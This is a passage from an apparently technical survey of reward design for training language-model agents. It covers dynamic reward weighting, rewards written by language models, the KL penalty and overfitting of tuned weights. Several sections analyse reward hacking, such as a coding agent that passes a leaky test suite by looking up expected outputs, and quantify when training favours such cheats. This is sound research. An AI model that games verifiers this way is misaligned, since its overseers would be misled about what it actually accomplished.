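An alternative is to adjust the weights within a single run. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Sorg and colleagues, who in 2010 improved reward parameters by gradient ascent while the agent learned. A method that adjusts the weights to improve the outcome measure in this way has to estimate how changing them will affect what the agent learns, which adds a second optimisation on top of the first. Two recent methods for language models avoid this second optimisation by setting the weights from training signals instead of the outcome measure.

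Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use gradients. Let J_i be the expected reward from objective i alone, and ∇J_i the direction in which the model's parameters should move to raise it. At each step, the method computes

I_i = ∇J_i · Σ_k ∇J_k

and multiplies each weight w_i by exp(s·I_i), where s is a step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large, which suggests that the model has much left to learn about it, or if its gradient points the same way as the others.

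Suppose two objectives start with weights of 0.5, their gradients have lengths 2 and 1 and are at right angles, and s is 0.1. Then I_1 is 4, I_2 is 1, and the weights become 0.57 and 0.43. With only two objectives, the angle between the gradients doesn't affect the weights, because ∇J_1·∇J_2 appears in both I_1 and I_2 and cancels in the rescaling. Weight therefore moves to the objective with the larger gradient. Units also matter again, because multiplying a reward by ten makes its gradient ten times as long.

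The rule assumes that the total gradient is a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients. To keep this true, Lu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of each reward and effectively switched off clipping, which normally limits the size of an update. The method therefore doesn't help choose the KL weight β. Adding closeness to the reference policy as another objective wouldn't work well, because training starts at that policy, where the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. With equal starting weights, that objective would lose weight from the first step.

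Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with yes-or-no rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and adjusted the weights during training. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the best checkpoints trained with adjusted weights averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens. Three sets of fixed weights gave similar accuracy, 83.0% to 83.6%, but used more tokens, 831 to 861.

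Dynamic weighting appears to clearly improve length without reducing accuracy, but changing the training settings did about as much for fixed weights. In the paper's earlier experiments, which used a different learning-rate schedule, fixed weights of 0.25 on accuracy and 0.375 on each of the others gave 83.7% accuracy and 650 tokens. Dierkes and colleagues described this dependence on training settings.

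The earlier experiments also give a rough idea of the noise. They included a simpler method that keeps the designer's weights but multiplies every reward in a training step by the same factor, between 0.5 and 2. The factor is higher when the latest checkpoint reaches a trade-off that no previous one matched. Under standard GRPO the factor should have no effect, because group standardisation cancels it. Yet compared with fixed weights, average length changed by −82, −4 and +81 tokens in the three settings. Differences of 80 tokens may therefore be chance, though the gradient method's advantage over its own baselines is larger, at 181 to 211 tokens.

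On two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were consistently less accurate. Dynamic weights can't remove a real conflict like this between objectives, and Lu and colleagues report limited gains on both models.

### Weighting rewards by how much they vary

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use a cheaper signal. If a reward is almost the same for every run in a batch, they argue, what variation remains is mostly noise and shouldn't steer the update. For each reward they compute the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation over the batch divided by the mean:

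CV_k = σ_k/μ_k,  w_k = CV_k/Σ_j CV_j

If a share p of runs earn a yes-or-no reward, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). It is 3 when 10% of runs earn the reward, 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. An agent that rarely succeeds therefore gets a large weight on success, which is usually what a designer wants.

The rule works badly for trust because it shrinks the penalty for each violation as violations become rarer. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed and 90% follow the rules. Success gets a weight of 0.75 and compliance 0.25, so a violation lowers the reward by a third as much as a success raises it. When compliance rises to 99%, its weight drops to 0.10, and a violation lowers the reward by only a tenth as much. By contrast, the weight set by a multiplier with a limit of zero never falls. He and colleagues let the designer multiply each weight by a fixed priority, which could restore the penalty,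 but someone has to choose that priority by hand.

He and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to a reward also changes the coefficient, even though it doesn't change which runs are better. This matters in practice because rewards that can be negative need such a constant before the formula works.

They trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. GDPO standardises each reward separately.

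| Model and algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient-based weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| 3B, GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| 3B, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |

SAW scores highest in every row, beating equal weights by 0.08 to 1.04 points. Each figure averages four evaluations, which doesn't capture the variation between training runs. On the 800 tasks that take several turns, which are the closest to an agent's work, every model scored below 5%, and SAW's effect ranged from about three more tasks solved to one fewer.

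The saving in time is much clearer. SAW added less than 3% to the time of each training step, while the gradient-based method added 159% to 189% because it needs extra passes through the model for each objective. Nearly tripling the training time is hard to justify if dynamic weights improve accuracy by only about a point.

SAW also doesn't fix the vanishing weight under GRPO, because it changes the weights before group standardisation. Under GDPO, it changes them after standardisation, so they keep their effect.

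### Language models that write the reward

Search and dynamic weighting both start from terms that a person has chosen. In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model chooses the terms too. According to Lee and colleagues, the language model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains an agent on each, and the language model revises the best one using statistics on each component. This is the same two-level loop, with a language model replacing the outer search algorithm.

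Ma and colleagues built a system of this kind for Gran Turismo. Its one-sentence goal was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, including the weights, and the system trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model then compared the agents in pairs, and a person commented on the winner. Each search needed twenty shortened training runs of about two days each before the final run.

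All ten searches produced an agent whose collisions and time off the track were no higher than the worst values among five GT Sophy agents. Three of the ten agents finished ahead of GT Sophy on average. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of ten stayed within those limits.

The language model was good at choosing terms. All 200 of the reward functions it wrote in these searches contained terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track. It seems to have been worse at choosing weights. Ma and colleagues found that changing only the weights could make nearly every reward function, even a poor one, correlate almost perfectly with the best one on recorded driving.

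They then tested whether new weights would improve a poor reward. They took the final rewards from two poor searches, fitted the weights to match the best reward on the recorded driving, and retrained the agents. One agent improved, while the other gained places but collided more than they had expected from the match. A likely reason is that the recordings came from policies of a single training run, and a new agent can drive into situations they don't cover, where two closely matched rewards may still differ. Two cases are too few to show how often retuning works. The procedure also needs a good reward to match, so another method has to find that reward first.

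Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent addresses a weakness in Eureka's feedback. Component statistics can look the same whether a robot pushes a package to its target or throws it there. In Reward Design Agent, a vision-language model splits the instruction into subtasks, analyzes videos of the trained agent, scores each subtask and explains what went wrong. It then revises the reward code.

On the package task, one candidate produced a humanoid that leaned on the box with its torso instead of using its hands. The system then multiplied the reward for moving the box by a measure of contact with both hands. This is a gate like the one in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, except that here progress counts only when the robot follows the instruction. The robot was delivering the box from early in the search, but the policy's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over five rounds,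 compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 for following instructions and 0.42 for success. Eureka averaged 0.47 for following instructions and scored slightly higher on success, while the benchmark's human-written rewards averaged 0.25 and 0.08. On twelve simpler robot-arm tasks, the two automated systems scored similarly, and both beat the human-written rewards.

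In a test on selected tasks, increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight raised success from 0.20 to 1.0, but each candidate needs its own training run. An elaborate system isn't always necessary. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that combinations of simple design choices beat the earlier methods it tested when training budgets were equal.

### Whatever the measure rewards

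All the methods that search for a reward share a weakness: they optimise the measure they are given, even when that measure is flawed. Eureka optimised a success rate that counts a thrown package as delivered. The Reward Design Agent did better on instructions partly because it optimised for them. GPT-5 scored the videos during the search, and GPT-4.1 scored them in the final evaluation. Two models from the same company may well overlook the same faults, so a person might see a smaller gap. SAW's second experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, is even more circular, because the same language model and scoring guide supplied both the training reward and the final score.

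So when search sets the weights in an agent's reward, the designer still has to decide how much success a unit of cost is worth. If O counts only success, the search favors weights that keep cost down or prevent violations only when they happen to raise success. If O is success minus 0.3 times cost, somebody has chosen the 0.3, though in doing so they have at least stated what the designer wants. For trust, a designer can put a limit into the measure, as Ma and colleagues did in their final evaluation by ranking last any agent that exceeded the thresholds for collisions or time off the track.

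People can also be wrong about what they want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes scoring a reward by how well its ranking of behaviour matches a person's, and warns that the score may mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their actual ones. Ma and colleagues used a version of this score to discard poor rewards before training. The score needed about 100 comparisons to predict which agents would do well, but each search collected at most 40.

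Even a correct measure can cover too few situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write rewards with particular training scenarios in mind. They suggest treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and having the agent act cautiously in situations the designer may not have considered.

The same caution applies to search. On the easier of the two invented tasks, with β at 0.1 and outcomes measured as success minus 0.3 times cost, the agent scores 0.87 when λ_C is 0.3 and 0.94 when λ_C is 1.5. A search run only on this task would correctly select 1.5, but that weight made the agent give up on the harder task.

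## Whether the KL penalty is worth its weight when success is verified

The KL penalty has long protected against mistakes in the rest of the reward. When a program verifies success, fewer such mistakes are likely, and many researchers now set the penalty's weight, β, to zero. Others keep the penalty because verifiers accept some wrong work, and because it helps preserve abilities of the starting model that no verifier scores.

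### A safeguard designed for learned rewards

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models to write text that a reward model scored highly. A reward model is a network that predicts which text people would prefer, and its predictions are reliable only for text like the samples people compared. A policy that moves far enough from those samples can produce text that the reward model overrates, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty, β·log(π/π_ref), from the reward.

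They also let the training code adjust β. The designer chooses a target K for the divergence, measured in nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), and after each batch the code computes

e = clip((KL − K)/K, −0.2, 0.2),  β ← β·(1 + 0.1·e)

If the target is 10 nats and a batch measures 15, e is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 batches to double. β works much like the multiplier on cost, with divergence in place of tool calls, but it never reaches zero. It keeps falling while divergence is below the target K, so the policy is expected to reach K, not just stay below it.

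The later paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. The experiments used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained policies on smaller models that imitated it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting point.

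*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward at almost no divergence and be no more useful than the reference. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the reference produces some overrated output with probability ε, and the new policy produces it with probability δ. The divergence is at most δ·log(δ/ε), while the gain is δ times the size of the error. If errors grow faster than log(1/ε) as outputs get rarer, a tiny δ is enough to earn a huge reward with little divergence.

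A verifier that returns 0 or 1 rules this out, because its largest possible error is 1. That holds even for a bad verifier, as long as every other term in the reward is bounded. The policy can still learn to produce wrong work that passes, which is the ordinary problem with verifiers.

### What a rare solution costs

The best argument against the penalty is that it taxes discovery. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in N attempts. A policy that always produces that solution has a divergence of log N, and it raises success by almost 1, so the change pays only if

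β·log N < 1

At N = 1,000 the divergence is 6.9 nats, so β has to be below about 0.14. The closed-form optimum changes smoothly around this threshold, because it multiplies the odds of the solution by exp(1/β). The table gives the share of runs in which an ideal learner produces the solution.

| β | Once in 10 attempts | Once in 1,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 12.9% | 0.01% |
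| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The KL penalty's effect depends heavily on β. At β = 0.2, it suppresses most of what reinforcement learning might discover. At β = 0.001, the penalty for making a one-in-a-million solution nearly certain is 1.4% of the credit for a success, which would hardly affect an ideal learner.

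Real training also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the solution, such as its phrasing at each step, and in long runs these changes account for most of the KL penalty. If a run contains 20,000 tokens and each is 0.001 nats away from the reference, the agent has drifted by 20 nats. Learning to always produce a solution that the reference produces once in 485 million attempts would cause the same drift. At β = 0.001, the penalty for this drift is 0.02. At β = 0.04, the value in the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, it is 0.8, which is most of the reward for solving the task.

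Whether the KL penalty should discourage incidental changes depends on what those changes are. It needlessly slows learning if the agent is only rewording its output, but it is the only term in the reward that penalizes a gradual loss of the ability to write readable reports.

Dropping the penalty also saves memory and a little time. The penalty needs a second copy of the model in memory to compute π_ref, plus a pass of that copy over every run. The pass adds little time. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) added one extra forward pass per answer for a different purpose, and the update phase of 200 training steps took 15.20 GPU hours instead of 15.13. The memory saving is more significant, at about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter.

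### What the penalty protects

The opposite case starts from the fact that, at the optimum, runs with equal reward keep the proportions they had under the reference. Suppose a coding agent's test suite accepts programs that merely look up the expected outputs. The reference solves the task honestly in 25% of its runs and cheats once in 10,000. With any positive β, an ideal learner keeps honest successes 2,500 times as common as cheats. With β at zero, the two score equally under the objective, and which one the agent learns depends on accidents of training.

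This protection is cheap because it needs only a small β, but it breaks down as soon as cheating earns slightly more. Looking up answers takes fewer tokens than working them out. If the saving is worth 0.1 in the reward, the odds of a cheat relative to an honest success rise by a factor of exp(0.1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is 2.7, and about one accepted run in 900 is a cheat. At β = 0.01 it is 22,026, and 90% of accepted runs are cheats. A designer who adds a cost penalty to a reward with a leaky verifier therefore needs a larger β than one who rewards success alone. (In this example β has to stay above 0.013 just to keep most accepted runs honest.)

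The problem is worse when the agent cannot solve a task honestly, because cheating is then the only way to earn any credit. If the reference cheats once in 10,000 runs, a policy that always cheats has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and β has to exceed about 0.11 to keep cheating below half of all runs. But the same β would also keep the agent from learning any honest solution that the reference finds less than once in 10,000 attempts, because the penalty depends only on how unlikely a run was to begin with. A penalty this strong therefore makes sense if the designer expects exploits to be more common than insights among the runs the reference almost never produces, which is less likely when the verifier is sound.

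The reference model also has abilities that the reward does not measure, such as following instructions in other languages or admitting uncertainty. Even a perfect checker for mathematics does not measure whether the model remains polite, and at β = 0 nothing in the objective preserves that behavior.

Keeping the penalty may also steady training when successes are rare. Under GRPO with β at zero, a group in which every run fails doesn't update the model, while a rare success reinforces everything in its run, including what was irrelevant to the success. A KL term in the loss acts in every group and pulls these accidental changes back. But the pull is proportional to β, so a coefficient small enough to be harmless may be too weak to help.

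### Why a published β does not transfer

Values of β aren't comparable between papers, though researchers report them as if they were. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward, on whether the code sums or averages the divergence over the tokens of a run, and on whether it puts the penalty in the reward or in the training loss.

If the penalty is part of the reward, summing it over the run's tokens instead of averaging it multiplies its strength by the number of tokens. For the 20,000-token agent above, at β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.8 if the code sums and 0.00004 if it averages.

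Averaging a GRPO loss over tokens doesn't change the ratio between reward and KL penalty. *iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective. For each token, it multiplies the run's advantage by the factor by which the token's probability has changed since the run was sampled, then subtracts β times that token's divergence. It adds up the results and divides by the number of tokens. Every token carries the full advantage of its run, and the division applies to both the reward and the penalty, so their ratio is the same as if the code had summed. Averaging per token therefore doesn't by itself make a β of 0.04 negligible.

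The cancellation holds only if the reward and KL parts have the same divisor. Han and colleagues used Dr.GRPO, which divides the reward part by a fixed maximum length (4,096 tokens in their training), and their formula puts a single KL term outside that sum. If the code averages that term over the tokens actually written, the penalty on an 800-token answer is about five times as strong, relative to the reward, as the same β would give under the formula in *iGRPO*.

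Group standardisation also changes the scale of the reward relative to the KL penalty. In a group of eight with one success, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 triples the reward part but does not change a KL term in the loss. A β of 0.04 then acts like 0.013 would on the raw reward. With four successes in eight, it acts like 0.02.

Moving the penalty into the reward would keep the two parts in proportion, but β would again cancel out in groups where every attempt fails. The rewards in such a group would differ only in the KL penalty, so the group would train the agent to return to the reference policy, whatever the value of β. This is a good reason to keep the KL term in the loss when using GRPO.

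Putting the KL term in the loss has its own drawback, which matters more for agents than for models that answer in one reply. The term adjusts each token according to the divergence at that token, regardless of what the token leads to. A KL penalty in the reward counts the divergence of the whole run, so an early tool call that leads the agent into an unfamiliar situation is also penalized for some of the divergence that follows.

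### What the usual estimator actually penalises

Training code can't compute the divergence exactly, because that would mean summing over every possible text. It estimates the divergence from the tokens the model wrote. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio itself, which is often negative for a single token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use an alternative that John Schulman described in 2020. With ρ = π_ref/π for the token in question, the estimate is

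ρ − log ρ − 1

This is never negative, and its average over the policy's own tokens is also exactly the KL divergence. The trouble is that a training loss uses the gradient of the estimate and not its value. Hatamizadeh and colleagues derive the resulting contribution to the update as

β·(ρ − 1)·∇log π

Averaging this over the policy's choices gives β·Σ π·(ρ − 1)·∇log π. Since Σ π·∇log π is zero and π·ρ equals π_ref, this simplifies to β·Σ π_ref·∇log π, the direction that lowers KL(π_ref ‖ π). This is the forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the usual KL. Code that puts this estimator in the loss therefore reports the usual KL but applies a gradient that lowers the forward KL.

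The usual KL penalises rare solutions much more heavily than the estimator's gradient, which is that of the forward KL. If a decisive token had a probability of 0.001 under the reference and now has 0.9, the usual KL pulls it down with a weight of about 6.8β, where 6.8 is the logarithm of 900, and the weight is larger for rarer tokens. The estimator's gradient pulls it down with a weight of just under β, and the weight never exceeds β. When a choice rests on one such token and success earns an unstandardised reward of 1, the best probability under the forward KL is roughly 1 − β, however rare the solution was. At β = 0.2 and N = 1,000 that is 80%, compared with 12.9% under the usual KL. The log N penalty on rare solutions therefore applies in full when the KL term is in the reward, and much more weakly in the form that GRPO code often uses.

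In exchange, the forward KL penalizes the policy for abandoning what the reference used to do. A token whose probability fell from 0.5 to 0.01 gets an upward push of 49β when the policy produces it. But the policy produces it only once in a hundred tries, and a token it never produces gets no push. The protection therefore comes from rare, large updates, and a short training run may not include any.

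The technical report on *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that multiplies the KL estimate by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the run. This adds the estimate, ρ − log ρ − 1, to the gradient's existing weight, 1 − ρ. The sum is −log ρ, the weight that the usual KL requires. Because the correction changes the gradient, the same β applies a different penalty than it did before.

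### What happened when researchers changed β

Two recent papers varied β while a verifier scored final answers. In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition-style mathematics problems. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used the same collection of problems. They apparently trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, since their score at β = 0 matches that model's main result exactly. The table averages five mathematics benchmarks for the first paper and gives the average reported in the second.

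| β | Xu and colleagues, one attempt | Xu and colleagues, 256 attempts | Hatamizadeh and colleagues, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | 77.4% | 69.87% |
| 0.0001 | – | – | 70.23% |
| 0.0005 | 43.0% | 77.1% | – |
| 0.001 | 42.5% | 77.0% | 69.31% |
| 0.01 | – | – | 69.91% |

In *AGPO*, accuracy on one attempt fell as β rose on all five benchmarks, with total losses of 0.9 to 1.6 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five scores at a given β come from the same trained model. Theory also doesn't predict the loss. The untrained model already solved 63.1% of the MATH test problems and 13.9% of the 2024 AIME problems on one attempt. Even at the AIME rate, removing every failure would require a KL divergence of about 2 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.002 at β = 0.001. If the effect is real, it comes from the penalty slowing training rather than from the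 penalty on the final policy.

The column for 256 attempts shows how many problems the model can still solve at least once, which is a fair proxy for abilities that training might destroy. The KL penalty did not raise this figure, which suggests that it did not protect those abilities.

The comparison with other algorithms in *AGPO* is stronger evidence for the same point. On the MATH test set, the untrained model solved 96.7% of problems at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO with β = 0.005 reduced that to 94.7%, and PPO with β = 0.001 to 94.8%. Without a KL term, REINFORCE, an older algorithm, reduced it to 92.3%, but a version that gave correct answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones kept it at 96.6%. The strength with which the algorithm reinforced successes mattered more than whether it had a KL penalty.

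Xu and colleagues' algorithm, AGPO, works on this principle. In a group with one correct answer out of eight, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38, while AGPO gives +0.83 and −1.12. AGPO mostly pushes wrong answers down and leaves the model's preferences among the rest alone, which serves part of the purpose of a KL penalty. Their finding that β = 0 is best may therefore not hold for ordinary GRPO, whose β they kept at 0.005 throughout.

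That choice also makes their main result harder to interpret. With β at 0.001, their method scored 76.3% on MATH, 37.4% on an olympiad benchmark and 28.5% on AIME 2024, against 76.2%, 37.5% and 28.4% for GRPO. The lead on single attempts appeared only when they removed the penalty. If GRPO would have gained as much at β = 0, their method's advantage is in the 256-attempt scores.

Xu and colleagues got their best results at β = 0, but training at that setting for hundreds of gradient steps led to a noticeable decline. Twenty passes through the problems, with 256 problems per update, come to nearly 600 steps, so the decline could appear in an ordinary training run. AGPO is probably more prone to it than GRPO, because it still penalises every run in a group where all of them failed, which pushes the model away from those runs without pushing it towards a successful one. Anyone who drops the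 penalty should watch held-out scores and be ready to stop training.

In *iGRPO* the choice of β made no clear difference. The four scores are within a point of one another and show no trend, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose zero because it is simpler. Two features of the method make this an easy test of training without the penalty. Training made only one pass through the data, which left the model little time to drift from the reference. The model's own best draft is also included in the prompt for the attempt that is scored, and the reference is given the same prompt. If the reference would find a solution once in 1,000 attempts without a draft, but would copy a correct draft half the time, the divergence needed to produce that solution reliably falls from 6.9 nats to 0.7.

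### When the reward is wrong, a small penalty does not help

If the argument for keeping the KL penalty is right, the penalty should matter most when the reward is flawed. The available experiments suggest that coefficients of the usual size are too small for it to make much difference in that case.

Han and colleagues combined a verifier with a second reward that the model computes from its own probabilities. It compares how surprising an answer is with the question in view and without it, using perplexity (a measure that is lower when the model finds a text more predictable):

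R_SA = (ppl(answer) − ppl(answer given question)) / ppl(answer)

Answers that draw closely on the question score high, and repetition lowers the score. Because the policy being trained also does the scoring, it can in principle raise its score by changing the scorer.

On Qwen3-4B, training on the verifier alone gave an average accuracy of 69.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, and adding the second reward with a weight of 0.2 gave 71.4%. Training on the second reward alone reduced accuracy from 53.0% to 21.0% and shortened answers from 765 tokens to 84. The paper's GRPO settings include a KL penalty with β = 0.001, which presumably applied in this experiment too. With the same penalty, training worked when the reward included the verifier and failed when it didn't. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, a penalty with β = 0.01 also failed to prevent collapse.

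*Where to Look* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an agent experiment. Its agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, moves through simulated rooms and turns its head until its view matches a target picture. It succeeds only if it stops at exactly the right position and angle. The researchers first trained it to imitate expert runs with written reasoning, which brought its success rate to 24.8%. They then applied GRPO to isolated steps, rewarding the model for choosing the expert's action.

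With β at 0.01 and 0.05, the agent's success rate fell by 9.8 to 15.4 points, to between 9.4% and 15.0%. Even the larger coefficient, ten times the highest value in *AGPO*, did not preserve the starting model's ability. Under the same kind of reward, success also fell for a checkpoint trained without written reasoning, from 44.2% to 26.2%, and the share of its stops at the wrong place rose from 7.9% to 20.6%.

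The training reward never checked whether a run succeeded, and Li and colleagues blame that mismatch for the damage. The experiment therefore doesn't test the KL penalty under verified success, and it had no run at β = 0 to show whether the results would have been worse without the penalty. When Li and colleagues instead ran GRPO on complete runs in the simulator, starting from a stronger checkpoint, success went from 50.8% to 51.4%.

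It does illustrate a weakness of penalties on single steps, which is that slight declines at each step can add up to a much worse run. Suppose each action drifts by 0.1 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.005 per step, which a small gain in reward can outweigh. Over 30 actions the drift adds up to 3 nats, enough for the agent to routinely produce a run that the reference would produce once in 20 attempts.

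There is little evidence that β = 0 is safe for an agent that makes dozens of tool calls. The mathematics experiments verified success but involved no tools or environment, and the viewpoint experiment, which did have an environment, trained on the wrong signal. For mathematics with a reliable answer checker, the evidence does favour a β at or near zero, mainly because the penalty had no measurable benefit.

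### What developers do

Practitioners have moved towards smaller KL penalties, but not all have dropped them. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL term on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report finds that the best strength varies by domain, and that mathematics is among the domains that do well with a weak penalty or none. Of the 2026 papers, *AGPO* and *iGRPO* both set the penalty to zero for their main mathematics results.

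*ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, kept the KL penalty for long training runs. Its starting model could already reason coherently, so there was more to preserve than in a model fresh from pretraining. To keep the penalty from halting progress, *ProRL* periodically replaced the reference model with a recent snapshot of the policy.

In the closed-form optimum, each stage between such resets applies the factor exp(r/β) to the result of the previous stage. After k stages the factor is exp(k·r/β), the same as training once with β/k. At β = 0.2, a solution that the reference finds once in 1,000 attempts reaches 12.9% after the first stage and 95.7% after the second. Resets thus reduce the penalty on rare solutions while keeping each stage close to a policy that someone can inspect before continuing. They also make rare exploits easier to reach at the same rate, so the inspection has to catch those.

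## How tuned weights overfit the benchmark

Suppose a team trains agents under twenty settings of λ_C, λ_T and β, then publishes the setting whose agent scores highest on its tuning set, along with the score. A second team uses the same weights and gets a worse agent. The setting may have scored highest by chance, or it may suit only the first team's tasks, or only the model and training algorithm that team used. The second agent may also match the published score but still disappoint, because the score doesn't measure something the second team cares about.

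Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, adapt a definition of overfitting from supervised learning. A context is one combination of task, training algorithm and settings. Write O(w, D) for the average outcome of agents trained with weights w in a set of contexts D. The weights w overfit the tuning contexts D₁ if some other weights w′ do worse there but better across the wider range D:

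O(w, D₁) > O(w′, D₁)  and  O(w, D) < O(w′, D)

Overfitting here covers tuned weights that suit only certain tasks or a certain learner. It doesn't cover weights that score well by luck, because O is an average over many training runs, or flaws in O itself, because the same O is used throughout.

### The luck in a winning score

Suppose all twenty settings are equally good, and each produces an agent that solves half of all tasks. The team tests each agent once on 100 tasks, so the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true success rate, so the winner appears to solve about 59% of tasks. It would solve about 50% of new tasks, so the published score is about 9 points too high.

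The amount by which luck inflates the best score grows slowly with the number of settings tried. A grid of ten values for each of three weights has 1,000 combinations, and the one with the highest score would look about 16 points better than it is.

The errors usually aren't independent, because every agent takes the same test. Suppose the agents solve half of the possible tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The choice of tasks then contributes 4 points to the standard error of 5, and chance in whether an agent solves each task contributes 3 (the squares add up, 16 + 9 = 25). An easier set of tasks raises all twenty scores together, so it doesn't affect which setting wins. Only the 3-point error differs between settings, so the winner's lead over the average shrinks to 5.6 points.

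Training seeds push the other way. Two runs with the same weights but different random seeds produce agents of different ability. If that ability varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, the error that differs between settings goes back up to 5 points and the winner's lead to 9. A bigger test barely helps. With 1,000 tasks instead of 100, the lead would still be 7.7 points, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from training. (A lucky seed does produce a better agent, so a team that deploys that very agent keeps the gain. Anyone who retrains with the same weights loses it.)

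Searching is still useful. If the settings' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the top-scoring setting will score about 13 points above the average, and about half of that gap will be real.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that which hyperparameters looked good could depend strongly on the seed used for tuning, across a range of algorithms and environments. They studied training settings, not reward weights, but reward weights can overfit to the tuning seed in the same way. Yet *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes tuning by hand, and tuning in a single stage, as common in the literature.

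### Weights that fit the tasks

The search selected λ_C = 1.5 because it was the best weight for the easier invented task, not by chance. Repeating the search with more seeds, or on more tasks of the same easy kind, would select the same weight, even though it makes the agent give up on the harder task.

Booth and colleagues saw people make this sort of mistake. They first surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training or research experience in the field, mostly PhD students, an hour each to train the hungry, thirsty creature from Singh and colleagues' experiment. Participants chose the training algorithm, its settings and the reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. The outcome measure was again the number of steps without hunger, and the ten best entries earned a $10 bonus.

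Food and water moved to two random corners of the grid each time a participant trained a new agent. The researchers later computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the creature as well fed as the best policy under the outcome measure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 people had therefore written a reward that worked for the easy layouts but not for the hard ones.

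One participant set the reward to −0.05 when the creature was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. The creature becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step, and it can't eat while thirsty. If the food is three steps from the water, the creature arrives still able to eat about 73% of the time. At nine steps, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids, that falls to 39%. At that distance, the best policy is to stay at the water and remain hungry, which earns a steady 0.5 per step.

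Most participants (83%) set their reward values by asking how good each state was. The ranking in this example is sensible, but the agent maximises the total reward, and 0.5 per step adds up. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. A reward given once per run avoids this problem, but an agent's designer can reintroduce it by adding a small bonus for each useful-looking step.

Tuning on more kinds of task makes the conclusions more consistent. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that tuned training settings on some of six domains and then evaluated them on all six. With 100 seeds per setting, conclusions varied notably less when the tuning used three domains than when it used two. Chance differences between seeds should have little effect with that many seeds, which suggests that most of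 the remaining variation came from which domains the tuning used. With two domains and only three seeds, the conclusions varied even more.

The weights that Ma and colleagues fitted to recorded Gran Turismo driving may be another case of overfitting. One retrained agent had unexpected collisions. That result is an average over three seeds, so new situations on the track are a more likely explanation than a single unlucky run.

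### Weights that fit the learner

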